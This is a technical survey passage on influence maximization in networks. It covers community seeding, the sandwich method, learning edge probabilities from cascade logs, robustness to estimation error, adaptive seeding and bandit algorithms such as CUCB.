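In the examples so far, the best seeds were close together. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, prove that the same holds for a class of random networks made up of large nested communities, each much denser than the one that contains it. They assume that every node needs r active neighbours to become active, with r at least 2, that even the most distant pairs of nodes are linked with a probability well above n^−(1+1/r), and that the number of seeds stays fixed as the number of nodes, n, grows. Under these assumptions, it is best to place all the seeds in the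 densest of the smallest communities.

In these networks, a community activates either almost completely or hardly at all, and once one has activated, it sets off every other community that a few active nodes can set off. The goal is therefore to maximize the chance that at least one community activates. Within a community, if the earlier seeds have failed to activate it, each further seed is more likely to succeed than the one before.

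The formula can be worked out for r = 2 in a very large community where the average number of contacts is the square root of the community's size.

| Seeds in the community | Chance that it activates | Chance that the last seed succeeds if the others have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 94% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 95% |

With two such communities and four seeds, placing two seeds in each leaves an 18% chance that both communities fail. Placing all four in one community reduces that chance to 0.3%.

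The square-root condition is hard to meet, since it requires 1,000 contacts per person in a community of a million. In sparser communities, a handful of seeds activates almost nobody, wherever they are, so a seeder needs a critical mass. When nodes need two active neighbours (r = 2), well over 1/(n · p²) seeds are enough, where n is the community's size and p is the chance that two members are linked. For a million people with 100 contacts each, 1/(n · p²) is 100. Placing 300 seeds in one such community would probably activate nearly all of it, while 30 seeds in each of ten such communities would barely spread. Several activations in one dense community are therefore more alarming to a defender than the same number scattered across the network.

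A planner may have to divide seeds among several communities. Dynamic programming does this by working up a tree in which smaller communities are nested inside larger ones. For each community and each possible number of seeds, it records the best achievable result, which for a larger community means trying every way of dividing the seeds between its parts. Schoenebeck and Tao show that this finds the optimum if influence between communities runs only one way. The guarantee fails when influence runs both ways, because the best plan for one part then depends on the influence that comes back from the others. Schoenebeck and Tao report that Angell and Schoenebeck used the method as a heuristic on arbitrary networks, after splitting them into a hierarchy, and found substantially better seeds than the greedy algorithm did.

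Ma's algorithm instead shrinks the network, removing unimportant nodes one at a time until the number left equals the seed budget. It chooses which nodes to remove using conditions under which the best seed set stays the same or nearly the same. On Facebook and Twitter data, it ran orders of magnitude faster than the methods Ma compared it with.

### The sandwich method

Another option is to replace σ with functions that the greedy algorithm can handle. Wei Lu and two co-authors introduced this approach, called the sandwich method, in *From Competition to Complementarity* (2015). It needs a submodular function μ that is never above σ and another, ν, that is never below it.

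1. Run the greedy algorithm on the lower function μ.
2. Run it on the upper function ν.
3. Run it on σ itself, without any guarantee.
4. Estimate the true spread σ of all three seed sets and keep the best.

Let S_ν be the seeds from step 2. The result has a spread of at least

(σ(S_ν) / ν(S_ν)) · (1 − 1/e) · OPT

The guarantee holds because the greedy algorithm gets at least 63% of the best value of ν, and that best value is at least OPT since ν is never below σ. The fraction in front is the true spread of the seeds S_ν divided by their upper value, ν(S_ν). If those seeds have an upper value of 800 and a true spread of 600, the fraction is 75% and the guarantee is about 47%. A defender can also conclude that no set of k seeds can have a true spread above 800/0.632, or about 1,266 nodes.

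The lower function gives a second guarantee, with μ(S*)/σ(S*) as the fraction, where S* is the best seed set. This guarantee can't be computed because S* is unknown, but it can be the better of the two. *Boosting Information Spread* (2016) uses only a lower function, because every upper function tested was much further from the true objective. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (2024) applies the full method to choosing which nodes to block, which is also not a submodular problem.

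How well the sandwich method works depends on how close the two functions are to σ. For fixed thresholds, an obvious upper function treats every threshold as 1, and an obvious lower one assumes that nodes with higher thresholds never activate unless seeded. In the network with the group of 100, using the upper function places one seed in the large group and one in a pair. It predicts 102 active nodes, but only 3 activate. Using the lower function places one seed in each of two pairs and activates 4 nodes, as does the plain greedy algorithm. The sandwich method therefore activates 4 nodes when the best choice activates 100, and it guarantees only about 2% of the best result. Ma warns that the method's results can be arbitrarily bad. They are poor in this network, but the low guarantee at least makes the problem visible.

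### Noticing that the greedy algorithm is failing

The simplest warning sign is a rise in the gains that the greedy algorithm reports. If σ is submodular, each seed adds no more than the one before, so a rise larger than sampling error proves that σ isn't submodular. In the example with two groups of four, the gains are 1 and then 3.

Steady or falling gains do not rule out increasing returns, though. In the network with the group of 100, the greedy algorithm gains 2 and then 2 again, so its output shows no sign of a problem, but the increasing returns are in a part of the network that it never tried.

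A better test is to seed several nodes from the same community at once and compare their estimated joint gain with the sum of their separate gains. Under submodularity, the joint gain can't be larger than the sum. Two nodes in the group of 100 gain 1 each alone but 100 together, so their ratio of separate to joint gains is 0.02. The smallest such ratio anywhere in the network is called the submodularity ratio γ, and the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 1 − e^−γ of the best spread. That is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5, and 2% for γ = 0.02. Testing a sample of groups gives only an upper bound on γ, so it can reveal a low γ but can't rule one out. *Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (2022) found that γ can be 0 for its objective, in which case the guaranteed fraction is also 0.

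Another useful check on the greedy seeds is to put the whole budget into one community, simulate the cascade, and repeat this for every community. With a few hundred communities, this takes a few hundred estimates of σ, far fewer than the greedy algorithm needs. If any of these seed sets beats the greedy seeds, the greedy algorithm has not found the best set. On the network with the group of 100, this test finds the best pair immediately.

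The upper function from the sandwich method can limit how much better another seed set could do. In the same network, the greedy algorithm reaches a value of 102 on this function with two seeds, which is guaranteed to be at least 75% of the maximum, so no pair can activate more than 136 nodes. The greedy seeds activate 4. The upper function may just be loose, but a gap that large is a good reason to try concentrated seeds before accepting the result.

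## Estimating the probabilities and guarding against errors in them

Choosing seeds under IC requires a probability for every edge, but social network data doesn't include these probabilities. A planner may have a log of past cascades, such as who rated which film and when. The log records when each person became active in each cascade, but not who activated them.

### From a log to edge probabilities

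Take one node v in one cascade, and let p_u be the probability on the edge from a neighbour u to v. Let A be the neighbours that became active exactly one step before v, and F those that became active earlier. Under IC, every neighbour in F tried and failed, and at least one neighbour in A succeeded. The probability of this is

Π_{u in F} (1 − p_u) · [1 − Π_{u in A} (1 − p_u)]

If v never activates, all its active neighbours belong to F and we omit the bracket. Neighbours that became active at the same step as v, or later, never tried to activate it. Multiplying these terms over all nodes and cascades gives the likelihood, and the usual estimate is the set of probabilities that maximizes it. Each edge's probability appears only in the terms of the node it points to, so we can estimate one node's incoming edges at a time.

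The bracket causes the difficulty because, when several neighbours became active just before v, the log doesn't record whose attempt succeeded. Saito, Nakano and Kimura dealt with this in 2008 using expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for partly hidden data. EM starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

1. Use the current probabilities to work out the chance that each neighbour's attempt succeeded, given that at least one did. For a neighbour u in A, this is p_u divided by the bracket.
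2. Set each edge's new probability to its expected number of successes divided by its number of attempts.

Suppose v has two neighbours, a and b, and the log holds ten cascades.

| Active just before v | Cascades | Cascades in which v activated next |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 4 | 1 |
| b only | 4 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Both probabilities start at 0.5. When both nodes try, at least one succeeds with probability 0.75, so each gets credit for 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, of a success. (The two credits sum to more than 1 because both attempts may have succeeded.) Node a then has 1 + 2 · 2/3 = 2.33 expected successes in six attempts, which gives a new probability of 0.39. Node b has 3.33 in six, which gives 0.56. The next round gives 0.34 and 0.59, and the values settle at about 0.31 and 0.61. Node b gets more of the credit for the shared cascades because it succeeded more often when it tried alone.

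If a and b had always been active together, and v had followed 75% of the time, it would be impossible to tell from the log how much each influenced v. Edge probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would fit the log as well as 0.75 and 0. Both pairs predict v equally well as long as a and b keep activating together, but cutting the edge from b lowers v's chance of activation to 50% under the first pair and leaves it at 75% under the second.

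Real logs also don't divide time into discrete steps. When Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan (2011) applied EM to film ratings in *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization*, they had to treat every friend who had rated the film earlier, however long ago, as a possible influence. *Learning Asynchronous-Time Information Diffusion Models and its Application to Behavioral Data Analysis* (2012) instead adds time delays to the model and fits them with a similar algorithm.

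Estimation is harder when the log omits some activations. Maximum likelihood must then sum over everything that might have happened unseen, which soon becomes intractable on large networks. Wilinski and Lokhov (2020), in *Prediction-Centric Learning of Independent Cascade Dynamics from Partial Observations*, replace the exact sum with a fast approximation called dynamic message-passing. With this approximation, the fitted parameters predicted each node's chance of activation better than the original model's parameters did, presumably because the fit compensates for the approximation's errors. Such parameters are useful for prediction but need not be close to the true probabilities.

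### When the edges are unknown too

Sometimes the log is all there is. A planner may know when each website mentioned a story, but not which sites copy from which.

*Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (2010) introduced an algorithm called NetInf for this case. It treats each cascade as a tree in which short delays are more likely than long ones, and scores a candidate network by how well its best tree explains each cascade. Adding an edge never lowers the score, and the gains shrink as edges accumulate, so choosing edges greedily guarantees at least 63% of the best score possible with the same number of edges. NetRate (2011) assigns a transmission rate to every ordered pair of nodes, with zero meaning no edge, and finds the rates that make the observed times most likely. The problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

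Netrapalli and Sanghavi showed in 2012 that, for IC cascades that die out fast enough, maximum likelihood recovers a node's d neighbours once the node has activated in on the order of d² · log n cascades, where n is the number of nodes in the network. Any method needs at least about d · log n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million therefore doubles the number of cascades maximum likelihood needs, while doubling d quadruples it. With a list of possible edges, such as a friendship list, the number needed no longer depends on n.

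These figures count a node's activations, so for a node that activates in 1% of cascades, the log must contain a hundred times that many cascades. This is awkward for a defender because the most important machines may hardly ever have failed.

### Learned and assumed probabilities compared

Much of the work on seed choice assigned probabilities by a simple rule instead of estimating them. Goyal and colleagues compared three such rules with EM on communities of 13,000 users of Flixster, a film-rating site, and 14,800 users of Flickr, a photo site. On Flickr, the activity that spread was joining an interest group. They chose 50 seeds with each set of probabilities and counted how many matched the seeds chosen with the probabilities EM learned.

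| Edge probabilities | Seeds shared with EM, Flixster | Seeds shared with EM, Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every edge | 6 | 0 |
| 10%, 1% or 0.1%, at random | 3 | 0 |
| 1 divided by the target's number of incoming edges | 3 | 0 |
| EM values, each changed at random by up to 20% | 44 | 44 |

Different seeds are not necessarily worse, since *Influence maximization in noisy networks* (2018) finds that many seed sets come close to the optimum. A second test, on cascades held out from the estimation, gives stronger evidence. For each film, Goyal and colleagues took as seeds the people who rated it before any of their friends did, then compared the predicted spread with the actual number of raters. The last two rules in the table that don't use the log predicted very large cascades almost regardless of the actual size. The 1% rule did well on Flixster only when the cascade was small. Learned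 probabilities predicted better overall, but nobody seeded the chosen users to see whether they spread anything further.

### Skipping the edge probabilities

Goyal and colleagues also proposed a way to choose seeds without estimating edge probabilities. In their credit distribution model, each person who rates a film divides the credit among the friends who rated it earlier, and these friends pass credit back to those who rated it before them. If s rated a film first, a and b followed s, and t followed both, t gives half the credit to a and half to b, and a and b each pass their half back to s. A seed set's influence on t is the average credit it receives over all the films that t rated. Adding this up over everyone gives a predicted spread without simulation. The predicted spread is monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies. The researchers report that the model's predictions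 were more accurate than those of IC with learned probabilities.

Credit comes only from films that t rated. The many films that t's friends rated and t ignored lower an edge's probability under EM but don't affect credit. A person who rated only one film, after a seed rated it, therefore counts as fully influenced.

One can also estimate a seed set's value directly from past cascades. Spaeh and colleagues study a version in which each cascade is a graph of who could have passed activation to whom, and a seed set's value is the average number of nodes it reaches in these graphs. This is the live-edge formula with recorded graphs in place of random ones. To avoid searching every graph for every candidate, their algorithm assigns each node a random number and stores only the smallest numbers among the nodes that each node can reach. The more nodes it reaches, the smaller these numbers tend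 to be. The running time is nearly linear in the total size of the graphs, and processing 100 cascades on a network of 1.6 million nodes took a few minutes. Those cascades were simulated, so the test is evidence only of speed. A real cascade also provides less information than a random live-edge graph, because it contains no data about the parts of the network it never reached.

### Good predictions, poor seeds

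A log that is good enough to predict spread may not be good enough to choose seeds. Suppose there are 100 candidates, each of whom activates 100 followers when seeded alone. Five of them have separate audiences, and the other 95 all share one. If every past campaign used a single seed, all the campaigns in the log reached the same number of people, and anyone can predict the total for the next such campaign perfectly. But nobody can use the log to identify the best five seeds, which would activate 505 people, counting themselves. Five candidates picked at random would activate about 130 on average.

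A few campaigns with two seeds would help here, but *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) shows that such data may not help in general. Each sample pairs a seed set, drawn at random from any fixed distribution, with the total it achieved. The total is a coverage function, which counts the items that the chosen sets cover, as spread does when every edge has probability 1. No algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best value from a polynomial number of these samples, even with unlimited computing time. This is true even though a polynomial number of samples is enough to learn to predict the function to within any chosen percentage on most new samples. If the function itself is known, the greedy algorithm guarantees 63% of the best value.

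In the proof, the candidates consist of groups of k, only one of which is good, and a large number of masking candidates. A small random seed set contains so few members of each group that the good group adds the same amount as a bad one. A large random seed set contains enough masking candidates to cover everything by themselves. In both cases, the total doesn't depend on which group is good, even though k seeds from the good group are worth far more than k from a bad one. The samples may reveal which candidates belong to which group, but they still don't show which group is good.

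There are several ways out.

If candidates hardly overlap, one can estimate each candidate's average gain when it joins a random sample and take the k highest. Balkanski and colleagues prove that this guarantees about (1 − c)² of the best value, where the curvature c is the largest share of its solo value that a candidate can lose when all the others are already seeds. For cascades, this guarantee is useful only when they barely spread, because a node can add only itself when every other node is a seed. If some node activates four nodes on average, itself included, c is at least 0.75 and the guarantee is at most about 6%.

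A log is more useful if it records the step at which each node activated. EM uses this information, whereas Balkanski and colleagues assume that the log gives only totals. *Network Inference and Influence Maximization from Samples*, by Wei Chen and three co-authors (2021), shows that step-by-step logs do allow a constant-factor guarantee under IC if past seed sets were varied enough. A planner who can run new campaigns can also test seed combinations that are missing from the log.

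### Small errors near the critical probability

Suppose 200 people all have edges to one another, every edge has an estimated probability of 1/200, and the budget is one seed. At first, each active person activates about one more on average. This is the critical value, below which cascades die out and above which some grow large. He and Kempe (2015), in *Stability of Influence Maximization*, computed the spread when the true probabilities are all lower or all higher than the estimate.

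| Error in every edge's probability | Spread if the truth is lower | Spread if the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66.5 |

The gap widens with the size of the group. Among a million people, a probability 20% below the critical value gives a spread of about 5 people, and one 20% above it gives about 98,000. At three times the critical value, a 20% error matters less, since an underestimate gives a spread of about 77% of the group and an overestimate gives about 94%.

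Suppose two groups of 200 people have the same estimated probability, but the true probability is 20% lower in one and 20% higher in the other. The estimates give no basis for choosing between the groups. A seed in the group with the lower true probability activates 4.3 people, compared with 24 in the other, even though it was an optimal choice on the estimated network.

Goyal and colleagues found that random errors of up to 20% barely changed the seeds. This is because their errors were independent from edge to edge. If we first draw an edge's error at random and then flip its coin, the chance of success is the edge's average probability, so independent errors that average zero leave the IC model unchanged. Errors shared by many edges are more dangerous. He and Kempe give the example of a group of people who under-report how often they ask for advice, or who post so little that their influence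 leaves few traces.

On a co-authorship network and a network of retweets, as well as on artificial networks, He and Kempe found that errors of 20% or more, if they all point the wrong way, can change the spread by as much as the optimized spread itself. Errors of 10% did much less damage, but their search can miss worse cases. With 20 seeds in random networks of 400 nodes, the relative effect was actually smallest at the critical probability, perhaps because a twentieth of the network was already active at the start. He and Kempe also prove that there is almost certainly no fast way to tell a stable network from an unstable one, even approximately. (An earlier version claimed that there was. They withdrew the claim after other researchers sent them a counterexample.)

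### Seeds for every plausible estimate

If the planner can't rule out several sets of probabilities, one option is to choose seeds that do tolerably well under all of them. Let Θ be the collection of plausible settings, σ_θ the spread under a setting θ, and S*_θ the best k seeds for that setting. Robust influence maximization looks for the k seeds S with the largest value of

min over θ in Θ of σ_θ(S) / σ_θ(S*_θ)

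The ratio measures how much the planner loses by not knowing θ. Maximizing the worst-case spread would be simpler, but when each edge has its own interval, the spread is always smallest with every probability at its lowest, so the planner would ignore all other possible values.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, assume that each edge's probability lies in a known interval. They run the greedy algorithm once with every probability at its lower end and once with every probability at its upper end, then keep the seed set that has the larger spread at the lower end. Let α be the spread of the chosen set at the lower end divided by the spread of the upper-end set at the upper end. For any probabilities within the intervals, the chosen set's spread is at least 0.63α times the best possible with the same number of seeds. The planner can compute α.

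On one Flixster network, where the log had an average of 318 observations per edge, α was only about 0.04, and the true worst-case ratio was no higher than about 0.12. Chen and colleagues conclude that there are too few data, but that conclusion depends on their strict requirement that the intervals hold for all 23,252 edges at once. An edge with an estimate of 10% therefore gets an interval about 29 percentage points wide, although its standard error is under 2 points. Even so, raising α to 0.8 took about 77,000 observations per edge when every edge got the same number, and 33,000 when the observations followed cascades from the current seeds. Observing only the seeds' own outgoing edges left α at 0.118, because the errors that mattered were on edges further from the seeds.

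No algorithm can fix this in general. If two large groups are near the critical probability, any single seed may be in the wrong group, so even the best possible ratio is close to zero.

*Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) instead uses a finite list of scenarios, which may include different topics, different months, or both IC and LT. Suppose hubs x and y share the same 100 followers, but only x can activate them in one scenario and only y can in the other. The network also contains two separate pairs of nodes, and in each pair one node always activates the other. With two seeds, choosing x and y activates over 100 nodes in either scenario. A greedy algorithm that maximizes the worst-case ratio does not choose them, because seeding x alone activates only x in the second scenario. It seeds one node in each pair and activates 4 nodes.

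With many scenarios, this becomes a covering problem in which the seeds must include a working hub for every scenario, since missing even one makes the worst-case ratio low. He and Kempe show that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best ratio, even with nearly ln|Θ| times as many seeds, where |Θ| is the number of scenarios. Their algorithm, Saturate Greedy, avoids this hardness result by using slightly more seeds than that.

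1. Guess a target ratio c.
2. For each scenario, compute the ratio that the current seeds achieve, but count nothing above c. Add up these capped ratios.
3. Add seeds greedily until the sum is almost c · |Θ|. The cap prevents a surplus in one scenario from hiding a shortfall in another.
4. If this took too many seeds, lower c. Otherwise raise it, and repeat.

Unlike the minimum, the capped sum is submodular. Choosing k(1 + ln|Θ| + ln(3/γ)) seeds, where |Θ| is the number of scenarios, guarantees at least 63% of the best ratio possible with k seeds, minus γ. With five scenarios and γ = 0.1, this requires about six times as many seeds.

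In He and Kempe's experiments, far fewer seeds were enough. They built scenarios from retweets on five topics, including the Haiti earthquake and US politics, and from six months of links between news sites and blogs. With 50% more seeds, Saturate Greedy and two simpler methods all matched, in every scenario, what k greedily chosen seeds would have achieved had the planner known the scenario. Accounts that were influential on one topic were mostly influential on the others. Saturate Greedy clearly outperformed the simpler methods only when the edge probabilities were extremely uncertain.

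That approach works for a short list of scenarios. If each of m edges has its own interval, the worst case always has every probability at one end of its interval, but that still leaves 2^m scenarios. The guarantee would then require more seeds than the network has nodes. He and Kempe tested a dozen of these scenarios instead. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the worst scenario for a given seed set.

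A defender who wants to bound the damage has an easier task, because raising an edge's probability never lowers the spread. The defender can set every probability to the upper end of its interval and compute the usual upper bound on the worst attack, which is the greedy spread divided by 0.632. This bound holds wherever the true probabilities lie within their intervals, but it may be very loose near the critical probability. In the group of 200 with errors of up to 50%, a defender would have to prepare for 66.5 activations from a single seed when the true figure might be 2.

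## Choosing seeds in rounds and learning from each one

All the methods so far choose every seed before the cascade starts. A seeder who places seeds in rounds can see what the earlier seeds achieved before choosing the next ones. In adaptive seeding, the seeder knows the edge probabilities and watches a single cascade to avoid wasting seeds on nodes that are already active. In online seeding, the seeder doesn't know the probabilities and estimates them by running many campaigns on the same network. Each campaign starts with no active nodes and new coin flips, so only the estimates carry over.

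### What a second look is worth

Suppose x and h each have edges to nine followers of their own, and y has edges to four. All these edges have probability 1 under IC. Another edge runs from x to h with probability 1/2, and the budget is two seeds.

Seeding x and h activates 20 nodes. Seeding x and y always activates 15 nodes and half of the time also activates h and its followers, for an average of 20. No other pair does better. A seeder can instead place x first and check whether h becomes active before choosing the second seed. If it does, seeding y brings the total to 25, and otherwise seeding h brings it to 20. The average is 22.5, which is 12.5% more than the best plan made in advance.

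Such a plan is an adaptive policy, a rule that chooses the next seed based on what the seeder has observed so far. Its benefit depends on what the seeder can observe. With full feedback, the seeder sees the entire cascade from each seed before choosing the next. With myopic feedback, the seeder sees only which immediate neighbours the seed activated. Either is enough here, because h is a neighbour of x. But suppose x always activates a middle node m, which activates h half of the time. Myopic feedback would then show only that m is active, which the seeder already knew, so waiting would gain nothing.

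### When the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee

The adaptive greedy policy works like the greedy algorithm, except that it uses the observations made so far. Let ψ be everything the seeder has seen, and let Δ(v | ψ) be the expected number of further nodes that v would activate, given ψ. The policy seeds the node with the largest Δ(v | ψ), waits for the feedback, adds it to ψ, and repeats until it has used the budget.

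Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified the property that makes this work. The spread is adaptive submodular if

Δ(v | ψ) ≥ Δ(v | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more. Ordinary submodularity says that a node's average gain never rises as seeds accumulate. Adaptive submodularity says that no observation can raise it, however the coins fall. If the spread has this property and no seed ever has a negative expected gain, the adaptive greedy policy guarantees the usual 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves.

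IC with full feedback qualifies. Suppose one seeder has observed ψ and another has observed the larger ψ′, and every edge that neither has observed gets the same coin flip in both cases. If v would newly activate some node w after ψ′ but not after ψ, the live path from v to w must include an edge that only the second seeder has observed. With full feedback, a seeder observes an edge only when the node at its start is active. That node would already have activated the rest of the path, including w, so w can't be a new activation.

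The conference version of the paper made the same claim for myopic feedback, but Golovin and Krause later retracted it and gave a counterexample with three nodes. Node u always activates v, and v activates w with probability, say, 90%. After seeding u, the seeder sees that v is active but can't see whether w is, so seeding w would gain only 0.1 on average. If the seeder also seeds v, the feedback shows whether the edge to w is live. If it isn't, seeding w gains 1, ten times as much as before the observation.

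Chen, Peng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization* that LT isn't adaptive submodular with either kind of feedback. In the earlier example of a node v with two neighbours, a and b, each of weight 1/2, seeding b first gains 1.5 on average. If the seeder instead seeds a first and sees that it fails to activate v, v's threshold must be above 1/2, so seeding b is then certain to activate v and gains 2.

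Where the property holds, CELF's shortcut of reusing old gains as upper bounds still works. On two sensor-placement problems, it made the adaptive policy roughly 4 to 40 times faster. A seeder with a target number of activations can also stop as soon as the cascade reaches it. But for a target of 1,000 nodes, Golovin and Krause's bound guarantees only that the greedy policy uses, on average, at most about 63 times as many seeds as the best policy.

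### How much adaptivity can gain

The adaptivity gap is the best adaptive policy's expected spread divided by the spread of the best seed set chosen in advance, in the worst case over all networks and budgets. In the example with x, h and y, the ratio is 1.125. The tightest known bounds under IC appear to be these:

| Feedback and network | Gap is at least | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, any network | 1.58 | 3.16 |
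| Full, any network | 1.58 | n^(1/3), rounded up |
| Full, tree with all edges towards the root | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Full, tree with all edges away from the root | 1.58 | 2 |
| Full, edges only from one group of nodes to another | 1.58 | 1.58 |

*Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback* (Peng and Chen, 2019) proved the first constant upper bound for myopic feedback, 4, by turning any adaptive policy into a plan made in advance. The planner simulates a cascade, notes which seeds the policy would choose in it, and places those seeds in the real network without observing the real cascade. In the example, the planner chooses either x and h or x and y, and either pair averages 20.

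To compare the two, Peng and Chen give each seed of the adaptive policy three independent chances to activate its neighbours, which can only help the policy. They show that its spread is then at most twice what the simulated seeds would achieve with two chances each. A second chance at most doubles the spread, so the policy's spread is at most four times that of the simulated seeds with one chance each.

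In *Improved Approximation Factor for Adaptive Influence Maximization via Simple Greedy Strategies*, D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci (2020) lowered the bound to 3.16 by analysing the ordinary greedy algorithm directly. This algorithm uses no feedback and guarantees about 32% of what the best adaptive policy achieves with myopic feedback. The adaptive greedy policy guarantees about 39%. Peng and Chen had already shown that neither can guarantee more than about 61%.

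*On Adaptivity Gaps of Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model* (Chen and Peng, 2019) proves the full-feedback bound of 2 for trees that point away from the root. *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback* (D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci, 2020) proves the bounds for trees that point towards the root and for general networks. The general bound is 100 for a network of a million nodes, but the worst cases in these papers reach only 1.58, so it remains open whether watching the whole cascade can help enormously on some networks.

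These bounds compare optimal policies, which nobody can compute on a large network. Chen, Peng and their co-authors instead compared the adaptive greedy policy with the ordinary greedy algorithm, and found that feedback can make the greedy choice worse. Suppose that, after the first seed, A and B would each add six nodes, with no overlap. C would add five nodes, two of them shared with A and two with B. It would add two more if the first seed hasn't activated them, and there is a 40% chance that it hasn't.

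C's average gain is 5.8, so the ordinary greedy algorithm takes A and then B, and adds 12 nodes. The adaptive policy first checks whether the two extra nodes are active. If they are, it also takes A and B. If they are inactive, C gains 7, so the policy takes C, but A or B then adds only four more, for a total of 11. Checking therefore never helps in this example, and 40% of the time the policy adds one fewer node than the greedy algorithm.

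Under both IC and LT, and with either kind of feedback, the adaptive greedy policy at worst achieves 63% of the ordinary greedy spread. For some other submodular models with full feedback, its spread can be larger than ordinary greedy's by any factor. Chen and colleagues also give a more cautious variant that never does worse than ordinary greedy.

In tests on real networks, an adaptive algorithm can do better or worse than one designed to choose all seeds in advance. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) compares several methods for adaptive seeding. On a network of 1,589 nodes under IC, with 5% of the nodes as seeds, the adaptive algorithm EPIC activated 23.1% of the network, while IMM, which was designed to choose all seeds in advance, activated 24.8%. On a network of 116,893 nodes with 1% as seeds, EPIC activated 27.5% and IMM 25.9%. The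 paper's own method did best on both networks, with about 25% and 30%. These algorithms differ in more than their use of feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of waiting for feedback.

### When waiting costs more than it gains

None of these results accounts for the time spent waiting. With full feedback, the seeder has to let each cascade finish before choosing the next seed. If a cascade takes a week, placing 50 seeds one at a time takes almost a year. Placing them in five batches of ten takes five weeks and still gives the seeder four chances to adjust. Outreach workers have used such batches in trials among homeless youth.

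In the example with x, h and y, seeding x alone activates 15 nodes on average, and a well-chosen second seed adds 7.5. But the second seed may become impossible while the seeder waits, because a deadline passes or a defender reacts to the first. If this happens with probability q, the average is 15 + 7.5 · (1 − q). A q above 1/3 is enough to make waiting worse than seeding both at once, which activates 20 on average. Even without a fixed deadline, a later seed's cascade has less time to spread.

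Collecting feedback can also be expensive and error-prone, as D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci note. A seeder who mistakes an inactive hub for an active one would have done better to follow a fixed plan. Waiting for feedback is hardest to justify under IC with myopic feedback, because the seeder learns little and the best plan made in advance always achieves at least about a third of the adaptive optimum.

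### Learning the probabilities over many campaigns

In online seeding, the seeder wants each campaign to spread far, but also wants to learn about edges that earlier campaigns rarely tested. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must decide how often to try unfamiliar machines instead of the best one so far. Wei Chen, Yajun Wang and Yang Yuan's CUCB algorithm (combinatorial upper confidence bound, 2013) treats each edge as a machine, because there are far too many seed sets to treat each one that way. A single campaign then provides information about many seed sets.

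In campaign number t, CUCB does the following.

1. For each edge, take the share of past attempts that succeeded, and add √(3 ln t / 2N), where N is the number of attempts. Cap the result at 1, and use 1 for an edge with no attempts.
2. Run the greedy algorithm as if these were the true probabilities.
3. Seed the chosen nodes and watch the cascade.
4. Update the record of every edge whose starting node became active.

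The added term makes the algorithm optimistic about edges it has rarely tried. Suppose the budget is one seed and the only two candidates worth considering, a and b, have one edge each. By campaign 1,000, a's edge has succeeded in 40 of 400 attempts and b's in 1 of 20. The optimistic values are 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 for a and 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77 for b, so CUCB seeds b. If the attempt fails, b's value drops to about 0.75 for the next campaign. If b's edge keeps succeeding about 5% of the time, CUCB will seed b a little over 200 more times to make sure it wasn't just unlucky before returning to a.

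Regret is the total spread a seeder loses over T campaigns by not knowing the probabilities from the start. Even a seeder who knew them couldn't reliably find the best seeds, so the benchmark is only αβ · OPT per campaign, where OPT is the best possible spread, α is the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio and β is the probability that it succeeds. If OPT is 1,000 and αβ is 0.6, a seeder who averages 600 activations per campaign has zero regret despite reaching only 60% of the best spread, while one who averages 590 over 100 campaigns has a regret of 1,000.

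The 2013 paper claimed that its regret bound covered cascades, but its model didn't allow for edges that a seed set tests only by chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, corrected this. For a network with m edges, the main term of the new bound is

2γ · √(12 · m · T · ln T / p*)

where γ is the most that an error in the edge probabilities can change the spread, per unit of error. The number p* is the smallest nonzero probability with which any seed set's cascade tests any edge. Since the bound grows roughly with √T, the average loss per campaign shrinks towards zero. If there is a clear margin between good and bad seed sets, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

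A small p* makes the bound very large. In a chain of ten edges with probability 10% each, a seed at the start tests the last edge once in a billion campaigns, which multiplies the bound by about 32,000. *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Wang and Chen, 2017) removed this factor by using the fact that if a seed set's cascade hardly ever reaches an edge, an error in that edge's probability hardly affects the set's spread. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to estimate that probability accurately.

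Even so, the worst-case bound grows with n³ · √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network of 1,000 nodes, that is a billion times √T, while regret can't exceed 1,000 per campaign. The bound therefore doesn't improve on this trivial limit until the seeder has run about a trillion campaigns. CUCB may learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Learning to maximize global influence from local observations* (2021) makes a similar objection to earlier bounds, and proves bounds without explicit dependence on n for certain random networks, even when the seeder sees only local information.

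One way to learn faster is to share information between edges. *Online Influence Maximization under Independent Cascade Model with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Wen, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) introduced IMLinUCB, which can treat each edge's probability as a weighted sum of known features, such as how often two people exchange messages. The algorithm then learns a few weights instead of thousands of probabilities, and an attempt on one edge improves the estimates for all similar edges. If the features don't predict influence, the shared estimates will be wrong everywhere.

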